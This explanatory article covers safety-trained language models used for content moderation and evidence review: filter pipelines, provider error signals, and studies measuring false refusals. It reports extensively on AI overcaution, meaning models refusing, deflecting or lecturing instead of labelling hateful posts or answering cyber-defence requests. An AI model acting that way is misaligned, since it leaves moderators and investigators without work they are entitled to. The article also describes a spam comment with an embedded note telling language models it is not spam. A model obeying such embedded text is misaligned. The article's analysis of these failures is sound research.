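# Safety-trained language models that must read and classify abhorrent content

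## What are moderation and evidence-review systems asking a language model to do?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a service's rules or the law, and deciding what to do about it. Evidence review is similar: investigators and lawyers search seized phones, chat logs or company files for what matters to a case. Until recently, people did most of this reading, with help from fairly simple software. Since about 2023, they have also used large language models for some of it. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in text (and often images) and write text in reply.

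The companies that build these models train them to avoid hate speech, sexual abuse and violent propaganda, which is the material moderators and investigators have to read. So a model may decline to label a hateful post, a filter around the model may return an error, or the label may be wrong.

Language models are asked to read abhorrent content in four main settings. In platform moderation, a social network or marketplace asks a model whether a user's post breaks its rules. In child-protection triage, a service, hotline or police unit uses a model to rank files and messages so that people look first at those most urgent or most likely to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images, video or other content showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. In extremism research, scholars and analysts use a model to label, summarise or translate propaganda and forum posts, often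 thousands at a time. In legal review, lawyers ask a model which documents in a large collection are relevant to a case, and some of those documents record abuse or killing.

### One post, from upload to enforcement

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a social network with the caption "Refugees are vermin and should be driven out of this town." The post enters the network's trust and safety pipeline, the automated checks and human review it uses to find and act on prohibited content.

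Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known abusive files. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends a "perceptual" version, which matches a picture even after someone has resized or compressed it. Hash matching works only on files already found and catalogued, so for new images services add a classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to be abusive. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company checks uploads to its own products with hash matching for known CSAM, then with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, for new material.

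Our photograph shows a street and passes. The caption now goes to a small, cheap text classifier, mostly for reasons of speed and cost. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, checks more than 4 million chat messages a day between customers and couriers. In the talk *SafeChat*, Pereira explained that the company could not send them all to a large language model because each call took 2 to 10 seconds on average, while the chat system has a fraction of a second, and DoorDash would have had to pay for 4 million calls a day. Its engineers instead trained a small model only to approve messages that are obviously safe. The language model gets the rest, though accounts differ on how much that is. Pereira put it at under 10% of messages in the talk, while Pereira (2025), in a blog post also called *SafeChat*, reported that the small model alone handled 99.8%.

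The caption about refugees could well be in that remainder, because it contains no slur and "vermin" appears in many innocent posts about pest control. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual division of labour, in which small models handle most of the content and the language model handles grey areas such as sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment.

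*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard form of the model's input, a prompt *q* that joins an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and the content *C*. Given *q*, the model assigns a probability to each possible label *y*, where *y* = 1 means that the content violates the policy and *y* = 0 means that it does not. For our post, the instruction might be "Decide whether this post breaks the policy, and name the clause." The policy might forbid comparing people to animals because of their religion, ethnicity or refugee status, but exempt posts that quote such language to condemn it. The content is the caption, perhaps with the user's profile and recent posts. The model returns its answer in a fixed format that other software can process.

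DoorDash asks its language model to score each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, and the company's response depends on the severity. It masks a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, blocks an insult, and after a threat also lets the person threatened cancel the order at no charge. Pereira argues that scores let engineers change a threshold later without rebuilding anything.

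Human reviewers then check at least the severe and doubtful cases. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of combining a model's output with human judgement on hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation. One was to remove clearly harmless items from the queue before a person sees them, and another was to point out reviews that look mistaken. At the enforcement stage, the network may delete the caption, restrict the account or leave the post up, and the user may appeal. If the photograph had been CSAM, the service would also have had to consider reporting it to the authorities. In the United States, such reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that runs a central reporting line.

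### Why services want a language model in the chain

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, often thousands of them. If the network decides to protect refugees as a group, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. With a language model, somebody only has to edit a line of the prompt, which *Case as Judge* (2026) identifies as the main attraction of putting the policy there. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, an early statement of the idea, estimated that this approach cut the time for developing a policy from months to hours.

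The model can also use context to distinguish cases that a list of banned words would treat alike. The same caption might come from a man who has posted forty others like it, or from a refugee charity showing the public the mail it receives. The model can also give a reason for its label, which a reviewer can check and a service can pass on to the user. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long comment threads for reviewers and draft explanations for users who appeal.

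Moderation systems must also work at a large scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviews billions of items. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to more advanced AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta found that the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These are the company's own figures for one category of content. People at Meta still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

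Automation is also meant to protect human reviewers, who otherwise have to look at the worst material all day. If a model sorts an image or message reliably, a person may not have to open it. OpenAI gave mental stress among moderators as a reason to automate in an early post on GPT-4. In its CSAM guidance, the company asks developers for review tools that limit unnecessary exposure and for staff well-being programmes.

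According to *Case as Judge*, small changes in how a policy is worded or laid out in a prompt can change the model's decision on the same post. One answer is to test each prompt before using it. In the system that *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes, a model and its prompt must first come close enough to human decisions on a set of examples labelled by policy experts. The team repeats the check later in case the policy, the content or the model has changed.

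*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that moderation also includes deliberation, appeals and a community's sense of its own values, and that AI "can only look backward". This seems right as an argument against handing over all of moderation, but it is weaker against using a model for one stage while people write the policy and hear the appeals.

### Precision and recall

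Precision and recall measure how well any of these systems detects its target content. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a system flags 120 posts, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80/120, or about 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly violating: 80 out of 120, or about 67%. The other 40 flags fall on innocent posts.
- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the system finds: 80 out of 100, or 80%. It misses 20.

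Accuracy is a poor guide here. This system classifies 9,940 of 10,000 posts correctly (99.4%), but a system that never flagged anything would still score 99%.

Engineers can usually increase recall by lowering the score at which the system raises a flag, but this reduces precision. In its first design, DoorDash deliberately gave the opening layer high recall and low precision, because later layers could clear false alarms but would not receive any message the opening layer had missed.

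A better classifier can raise precision without changing recall. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for CSAM. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would open 480 fewer images. Recall would stay about the same, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is now about twice as likely to contain abuse.

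### Safety training and content filters

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, including hate speech. Safety training then teaches it to decline or soften certain requests. In outline, the developer writes rules for how the model should behave, people or other models write or grade sample replies by those rules, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies with good grades. A reply in which the model declines its task is a refusal, or a false refusal if the task was legitimate, such as labelling a hateful post.

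OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, a long document with examples of good and bad replies. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not always follow these rules. One is that training cannot cover every situation. Another is that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. This second reason matters a good deal for moderation, because if most of the hateful language in safety training comes with a request that the model should decline, the model could learn to react to the language instead of the request.

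A content filter is a separate classifier, run by the model's provider, that blocks inputs before the model sees them or outputs before the user does. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* apply filtering to nearly every OpenAI model it hosts on its Azure cloud service. The filtered categories include hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A filter that scores text for hatefulness will tend to give the caption about refugees a high score whether a bigot or a moderator sent it.

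### Reading harmful content and producing it

Here are two prompts that a model might receive:

> Does this post break the policy above? Answer yes or no and name the clause. "Refugees are vermin and should be driven out of this town."

> Write ten more captions like this one. "Refugees are vermin and should be driven out of this town."

A request to classify a hateful sentence and a request to write ten more like it can quote the same text, but only the second asks the model to produce new hate speech. A good answer to the first is a one-word label and the number of the relevant policy clause.

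OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to generate hateful content about protected groups, but tells it to comply when a user supplies such text and wants it translated, summarised or classified. It names content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. Its reasoning is that someone who already has the text gains little extra ability to do harm from having it transformed. The permission covers only material the user supplies, so a model may translate a manifesto but should not write a missing page of it, even for a researcher with a good cause.

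Under the Spec, a model should also treat quoted text as information to consider, with no authority to give it instructions. In OpenAI's spam filter example, a comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". The model should still classify the comment as spam.

Some tasks require a model to reproduce part or all of what it reads. A yes-or-no label repeats nothing, a summary repeats a little, and a translation of a hateful speech is itself a hateful speech in another language. OpenAI accepts this for most kinds of content, but the model must never produce sexual content involving minors, even by transforming what a user has supplied. Taken literally, the rule allows a bare label on an abuser's message but not a faithful translation of a graphic one, which an investigator may need just as much. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most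 recently in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention the rule on transformations.

Under the Spec, an OpenAI model should fulfil a moderator's request to label the caption. But the company calls the Spec a target for its models' behaviour. It may also block requests system-wide, outside the Spec's rules, so a request that the model would have answered can still fail.

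## Where does the request get blocked, and why?

A moderation request can fail at several points on its way to a model and back, and the software that sent it gets a different result at each. For example, when the earlier caption about refugees is sent with a policy and an instruction to name the clause it breaks, the provider's filter may reject the prompt before the model sees it. If the prompt gets through, the model may decline the task, or reply with remarks about prejudice and no label. The filter may then withhold the model's answer. The provider may also suspend the customer's account, which blocks all further requests.

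### The input filter

A company usually reaches a model through an API, an interface through which its software sends requests and receives replies. Azure's filter scores each prompt as safe, low, medium or high in each of its four categories. Azure never blocks text at the "safe" level. Microsoft defines the other three with long lists, of which this is a selection:

| Category | Low | Medium | High |
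|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Stereotypes; a slur quoted in a research paper | Insults; dehumanising language; Holocaust denial | Calls for violence against a group; praise of genocide |
| Sexual | Sexual anatomy in fiction; accounts of trauma with some graphic detail | Explicit descriptions of sex; fantasies about sexual abuse | Detailed descriptions of rape; any reference to underage sex; grooming |
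| Violence | Violence in fiction, without glorification | Threats; neutral references to genocide, mass shootings or terrorist groups | Terrorist propaganda; plans for an attack |
| Self-harm | Personal accounts, including requests for help | Encouragement to self-harm; mockery of survivors | Suicide methods; glorification of suicide |

By default, Microsoft Azure blocks prompts at medium severity and above. It would probably reject the caption, which dehumanises a group of people by calling them vermin. Read literally, the violence row would also make Azure reject a historian's neutral sentence about the Holocaust, but the same definitions count violent terms in historical or educational writing as safe. This makes it hard to predict from the definitions how the classifier would treat that sentence.

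When Azure rejects a prompt, the software that sent it gets an HTTP 400 error, the web's general code for a bad request, with the label "content_filter". The message in Microsoft's sample error is "The response was filtered", although another field gives the prompt as the cause. The documentation advises developers to modify the prompt and retry. That works for someone drafting an email, but a moderator cannot reword a post without changing the content that needs to be classified.

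Customers can loosen the filter without approval so that it blocks only high-severity text, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch it off. The "low" threshold flags everything from low severity upwards. One Microsoft page correctly lists it as the strictest setting, but another calls it the least restrictive. An engineer who relied on the second page could tighten the filter while trying to loosen it.

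Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in Azure's filter on eight languages, including English, German, Japanese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. A network with users in Ethiopia or Myanmar is therefore less able to predict what the filter will block. Azure also checks prompts by default for attempts to override a model's instructions. The person who posted the spam comment in the previous section made such an attempt by including a note to language models, and the filter could reject the moderator's whole request because of it.

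Google's design for its Gemini models is quite different. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the safeguards. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off by default because Google considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most uses, so the caption about refugees should reach the model.

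Other blocks stay on whatever settings a developer chooses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms against which protections are always active. This restriction matters most for child-protection work.

The signal that a prompt was blocked depends on which Google service the customer uses. On Google's cloud platform, according to *Safety and content filters*, a blocked prompt returns the block reason PROHIBITED_CONTENT and no answer. Google notes that this code usually means CSAM. In the newer interface for developers, the request fails with an HTTP 400 error and the code "prohibited_content". Software written to recognise one signal may miss the other.

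Gemini's adjustable filters also differ from Azure's in what they measure. In the developer interface, Google blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm is. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may get the higher probability, though the second describes a worse injury. A moderation team that turned these filters on could have crude insults blocked, because they are easy to recognise, while a veiled threat got through. On the cloud platform, the default method also considers severity.

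### The model's own refusal, and the answer that avoids the question

If the prompt passes the filter, the model can still decline. The software then receives an ordinary successful reply whose text is a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." There is no standard error code for this, and the wording varies. When the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, asked several models for political criticism, some refusals were very short and unexplained, while others cited law, policy or safety (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, 2026).

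Partial answers are even harder to detect. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) distinguishes hard moderation, a complete refusal to engage with the prompt, from soft moderation, which includes partial answers, changes of subject, referrals to a mental-health helpline, ethical discussion and even false statements. For the refugee caption, "I cannot assist with this request" would be hard moderation, whereas a paragraph on why dehumanising language hurts people, with no verdict on whether the caption breaks the policy, would be soft.

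The team sent 15 models 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages and from 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. Existing content classifiers missed too much of the soft moderation, so the researchers trained their own, which sorted it into ten types. Their whole method was more than 95% accurate when checked by hand. Soft moderation appeared in 14.3% of replies in the German setting and 24.9% in the Zulu setting. The models moderated hate speech, sexual content and generally unsafe queries more than political or religious ones.

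The study's queries included bare statements such as "I hate Jews" and requests such as how to build a bomb. A model may be right to lecture the first user or refuse the second, so these rates do not measure false refusals in content moderation. The study is more useful for showing that non-answers take many forms and that detecting the soft ones automatically requires a special classifier.

Lipphardt and colleagues also found that moderated replies were about half as long as the others and arrived faster. They take this as evidence that the filtering happens early. That is possible, but a refusal is short wherever it comes from, and a short reply takes less time to generate. A system that expects long answers could still use length as a simple warning sign, though this doesn't work when the expected answer is a single word.

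### The output filter and the account

Azure and Gemini can also filter what the model writes. A label such as "Yes, clause 3" contains nothing offensive, but if the moderator also wants the offending words quoted, or a reason that a human reviewer can check, the model has to repeat some of the post. The answer may then trigger the filter even though the prompt did not. This could easily happen where the filter is stricter for answers than for prompts, which Azure allows.

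Microsoft reports a filtered answer differently from a filtered prompt. The request returns HTTP 200, the status for success, and only a field called "finish_reason" shows that the filter intervened. Usually the response contains no text, though a long answer may arrive in part. If the answer is being streamed, meaning sent as the model writes it, the text stops when the filter detects a problem. A program that checks the status but ignores the field would treat a partial answer as complete.

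If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the model's answer goes through unfiltered, and the reply includes a note that the filter did not run. An answer that the filter blocks one day could therefore get through the next, even if the post, the policy and the model stay the same.

When a filter blocks an answer on Google's cloud platform, it empties the answer's content field and gives a reason for stopping. One possible reason is sensitive personally identifiable information, which has a filter that customers cannot configure. For an investigator who wants to extract names and identity numbers from a suspect's chat logs, this filter could be as much of an obstacle as the ones for violence or sex.

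Microsoft also monitors use of its OpenAI models across requests for content or behaviour that may breach its terms. This monitoring could flag a moderation team, which sends thousands of hateful posts from one account, day after day. Suspending the account would be the most disruptive failure because it would stop the harmless requests too.

### Telling a block from a refusal

The remedy depends on what blocked the request. A customer may be able to change a filter setting, but has to rewrite the prompt or change the model if the model itself refused. The source can be hard to find. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained on a Microsoft forum about refusals of harmless requests such as booking a medical appointment. The refusals continued after Mujtaba had set the violence and self-harm filters to their lowest level of blocking.

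In the replies, one forum member blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot configure. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying an older model, because GPT-5.4 models seemed somewhat more restrictive. Mujtaba eventually moved the deployment to another of Microsoft's data-centre regions and the refusals stopped, but nobody in the thread established why. This is a single complaint, but the customer had full access to the settings and still could not tell what was blocking the requests.

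On Azure, customers can partly check where a request was blocked, because Microsoft can return the filter's category and severity scores even at levels where the customer has disabled blocking. If the filter rates a prompt as safe and the reply is still "I cannot assist", the refusal probably came from the model or from some layer that the customer cannot see.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index in December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The index uses five sets of tests and includes child safety and self-harm. When the company examines how requests failed, it separates blocks by the API from refusals by the model.

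That separation is necessary because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. A closed model's score can therefore reflect its provider's filters as well as the model, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model. The score also gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, which suits the index's purpose, but someone choosing a model for moderation would want a separate figure for harmless requests.

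Comparing the same model with and without its provider's service helps show where requests get blocked. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek, a Chinese model available both as an online service and for download. They found a soft moderation rate about 15% higher, in relative terms, when they ran the model themselves, so removing the provider's service does not always remove the evasive answers.

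Other evidence suggests that the provider's service can strongly affect whether a request is refused. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models. Each set of three prompts posed the same task for a harmless human protein, one from a riskier organism and one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through the API of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as elsewhere, though a more cautious analysis gave a range of about 6 to 78.

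The team attributes this more to the access path, meaning everything between the customer and the model, than to the models themselves. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) fell under one reason, safety policy, and seemed to follow a few fixed templates. Changing the general instruction at the start of the prompt moved the refusal rates of the Claude models tested by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested.

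This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Automated judges assigned the reasons, and a model that had learned to refuse in one stock phrase could produce the same pattern without any filter. Providers also have special reasons to be cautious about biology, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Claude would decline to label a hateful post. They do show that a model can refuse more often without being better at separating risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best of the models at this but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

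### Why a model might refuse to label a post

A filter blocks the caption because it is designed to score text, not to judge the task. A model does receive the task, so its refusal needs another explanation. The usual hypothesis, raised in the previous section, is that safety training ties refusal to surface features of the text. If the training examples include hardly any requests from moderators, a model that refuses every prompt containing hate speech will do as well on them as one that refuses only requests for hate speech.

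Weidener and colleagues describe two earlier benchmarks that found similar behaviour. XSTest used 250 safe prompts and showed that models refuse safe requests when the wording resembles something unsafe. OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts and 32 models, found that models with stronger safety behaviour also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

The most relevant test on real work comes from computer security, where defenders have to discuss attacks in the attackers' vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 and now well behind the best. The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies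 for typical phrases, and they counted deflections and uselessly general advice as refusals along with flat ones.

By this measure the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of requests without them. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and none of the requests to read logs, a task that involves little of the attackers' language.

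Requests in which the user said the work was authorised, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), failed 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests without such a statement. Half of the requests that contained both a suspicious word and a statement of authorisation failed, but this figure is less reliable because the published percentages imply that it is based on only about ten requests.

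A difference like this could arise simply because students mentioned their authorisation when the request was already delicate. To check, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the authorisation, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statement itself caused refusals. But some of the fall may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer the same prompt on a second try. Repeating the original prompts the same number of times would show how much.

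The researchers suggest that a statement of authorisation may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people trying to trick them often claim to be security researchers. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a similar result from an informal experiment on a task closer to moderation, which involved asking four Claude and Gemini models to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones. Adding "for AI safety research" to the instruction increased refusals in some of the models. So a moderation team should test a sentence such as "You are an authorised trust and safety assistant" before relying on it.

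Campbell and colleagues also tested whether the models were reacting to particular words by training simple classifiers to predict which requests would fail. A classifier that used only the presence of suspicious words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers representing the meaning of a whole text, scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to be close in meaning to other refused requests. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a region of meaning near to harm, which includes much defensive work, and were not simply matching keywords.

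That conclusion seems plausible, but the classifier's success does not prove it. Embeddings capture almost everything about a text, including its topic and often its purpose, so the result shows that something in the request predicts refusal, but not what, and doesn't show that the models ignored intent. A stronger test for moderation would keep the hateful post fixed and change only the instruction, from labelling the post to writing more like it. If the refusal rate barely changed, the surface hypothesis would be well supported.

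False refusals are also harder to excuse in moderation than when defenders ask about attacks. An explanation of how an attack works is equally useful to an attacker, and the model cannot check who is asking, so refusing some honest defenders may be justified. A user who asks for a label already has the post, so the model does not need to verify who they are or rely on what they say. A model that takes account of the instruction should therefore refuse labelling tasks much less often than it refuses defenders. The next section covers how often models refuse to label hate speech in practice.

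### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also test the surface hypothesis by examining a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt as the model processes it. They can treat some patterns in these numbers as directions, along which a prompt can score high or low. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. When they strengthened it, the models refused even harmless requests.

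In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that refusal is more complicated than that, so refusing to write hate speech and refusing to label it may be different events inside the model. They tested three fairly small open-weight models on 11 sets of prompts. Some sets called for a refusal on safety grounds, including one about hate speech. Others asked for something the model could not do, or left out information it needed. One set contained harmless prompts that look dangerous.

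Each set produced its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and some pairs were close to 0. So the models did not represent every refusal in the same way. Safety and content-policy refusals resembled each other more than they resembled other kinds.

When Joad and colleagues strengthened the directions one at a time, though, each had nearly the same effect. On 200 test prompts, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the reply, such as whether the model cited a policy, asked for missing details or changed the subject. The team then broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features that shape the style.

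The internal differences mean that a model could in principle handle a moderator's labelling task differently from a request for propaganda. But a crude adjustment to refusal behaviour raises or lowers correct and false refusals together, which fits the OR-Bench finding that safer models tend to refuse more harmless requests. To reduce false refusals without increasing harmful answers, developers probably need training examples that teach a model to distinguish reading abhorrent content from producing it.

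The study leaves open whether features that respond to hateful text in the prompt can be separated from features that commit the model to declining, and the surface hypothesis depends on the answer. Joad and colleagues analyse features just before the model begins to reply, when both kinds may be active, and leave separating them to later work. If they are separable, a model could recognise the caption as hateful, which it must do to label it correctly, without that recognition pushing it to refuse.

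## How well do safety-trained models label hate speech?

A model labeling hate speech can fail by refusing or by giving the wrong label, and a single accuracy figure may not show how often it does each. Suppose a model receives 1,000 posts, refuses 100 and labels 810 of the other 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 90% if researchers ignore the refusals and 81% if they count them as errors. Some researchers instead count every refusal as a label of "hateful", assuming that only hateful posts provoke one.

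### Refusals to rewrite a hateful post

Some of the most detailed recent counts of refusals come from work on detoxification, the task of rewriting a hateful post without the hate. For example, the caption "Refugees are vermin and should be driven out of this town" might become "I don't want refugees to live in this town." *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on about 47,000 hateful or offensive English posts from three public collections, always with the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." The models were GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini and seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, all well behind the best current models.

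The study defines a false refusal as a refusal of an admissible instruction, no matter how toxic the attached post is. A refusal is correct only if the instruction itself is inadmissible, for instance because it asks the model to endorse hatred. The published rates include partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the post but adds a warning or a moral comment. A service could still use some of these rewrites after deleting a sentence.

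Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32% and depended on the posts as much as on the model. Mixtral had the lowest rate on the ParaDetox collection (3.7%) and the highest on HateXplain (32.5%). On the Davidson collection, rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral. Im and colleagues suspect that HateXplain drew more refusals because its posts name more social groups.

Another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, classified each reply as a refusal or not. In a sample of 200 replies, its labels differed from those of one of the two human annotators on 33, whereas the humans disagreed with each other on only 11, so the refusal rates are approximate.

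Some of these refusals may also not be false. The instruction requires the model to preserve the original meaning, which in some posts is itself hateful. A polite statement that refugees should leave town is still hostile to refugees, so a model that refuses to write it may be reacting to the meaning as well as the word "vermin". Labelling doesn't require the model to restate that meaning, so the refusal rates for detoxification probably overstate how often the same models would refuse to label.

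To see which targets drew more refusals, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means the models refused posts in that category more often than average. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, and 0.81 for gender and sex. A service that relied on these models would fail more often on posts attacking people for their nationality or religion than on posts attacking women.

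A separate classifier also tended to score refused posts as more toxic than the average for their collection. Swear words mattered less, and only about 20% of the refused posts in HateXplain contained one. This fits Campbell and colleagues' finding in computer security that the overall meaning of a request predicted refusal better than particular words did.

The team then ran five of the smaller models on posts in other languages. The models mostly refused less often than they had in English, but Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese posts. Im and colleagues think that safety training centred on English has left the models less sensitive to toxic Chinese, and doubt that the models are better at detoxifying it.

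They nevertheless used this gap to reduce refusals. They translated the English posts in HateXplain into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify the Chinese text, and translated the result back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The method relies on a weakness in the model's safety training, so it may stop working if the developer fixes the weakness. Translation could also cause labelling errors by removing a slur or coded phrase that the correct label depends on.

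### Refusals when the model only has to give a label

Labelling requires much less writing, and some recent small models hardly ever refuse it. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on German text, tested four open-weight models on defamatory posts. Gemma-4 E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and EuroLLM 22B failed to give a label for 0.02% to 0.03% of posts. Gemma-4 26B failed on 0.7%, and nearly all of those failures (648 of 657) came from one version of the prompt. Its output was a request for more information, because a post that attacks "them" doesn't make clear whom it targets. A human reviewer who saw only the post might make the same request. When the prompt included worked examples, the model was far more likely to choose a label anyway.

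*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine pictures and text, reports that GPT-5 refused to classify 261 of roughly 1,180 samples (22.16%). Most other models tested refused a negligible number. GPT-5 often refused hateful posts, but it also refused posts that showed a hateful symbol to mock or condemn it.

The researchers then presented the task to GPT-5 as adjudication, using a framework they call ARCADE, and refusals fell to 6.54%. A model that reacted only to a post's wording would refuse equally often however the task was framed, so the drop suggests that GPT-5 also responds to what it is asked to do. But the result does not show which part of ARCADE reduced refusals.

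GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had a similar problem. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) reported that it refused 144 of 487 memes (29.6%). Their prompt asked the model to describe the image, state the meaning of the text and discuss any stereotypes before giving a label. The refused memes included a neutral photograph of a Pride parade and another of Ethiopian Jews.

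To find the cause, the researchers sent each refused image again without its text. The model refused half of the images, and the researchers concluded that separate filters for images and text had each caused half of the refusals. But they did not send the text alone, so the refusals they attributed to text could also have come from the combination of text and image, or from chance.

Selvanayagam and Kurti scored each refusal as "hateful", which makes their accuracy figures hard to interpret. They present their main results as excluding refusals, but the four published counts add up to 487, the total with refusals included. On those counts, the model found 113 of 125 hateful memes (90% recall) and wrongly flagged 104 harmless ones. If these 217 "hateful" labels include the 144 refusals, the model itself gave that label only 73 times and refused to judge at least 40 of the 113 memes counted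 as correct.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models also sometimes refused to edit social media posts that contained hate speech or other offensive material. The researchers removed those cases from their later analysis to avoid biasing the results.

Refusals can also occur before the labelling step, in systems that translate a post into English and then classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some toxic posts. A model with further training on translation refused less often in every language tested, and classification became more accurate in languages with plenty of training data. People checked a sample of the posts that Llama had refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. This supports the view that training on examples of the legitimate task can reduce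 false refusals, at least for translation.

These studies used different posts, prompts and definitions of refusal, so their refusal rates cannot be read as a trend. They do show that a team cannot assume a more capable model will refuse less. The team has to measure refusals on its own posts, with its own prompt, and separately for images if users can upload them.

### Aligned models and uncensored ones

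*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, found that models with more safety training labelled hate speech more accurately than uncensored models. Uncensored models are open-weight models that were never trained to refuse, or from which somebody has removed most refusals. The models with more safety training reached 69.0% strict accuracy, against 64.1% for the uncensored ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safety training distorted a model's judgement of hate speech. The test covered explicit hate speech and implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt without slurs or open insults.

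The gap of 4.9 points is modest. It was 14.6 points in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint, where the aligned models scored 78.7% and the uncensored ones scored the same 64.1%. Because the aligned models' score fell by almost ten points between versions, the result probably depends a good deal on the choice of models, data or scoring.

One such choice is how to score refusals. A strict score would normally count a reply without a usable label as wrong. If this one does, refusals have already lowered the aligned models' score, and their advantage on the posts they did label could be larger than 4.9 points. If the score leaves refusals out, the aligned models' advantage in practice is smaller than 4.9 points, because a service also needs labels for the posts they refused.

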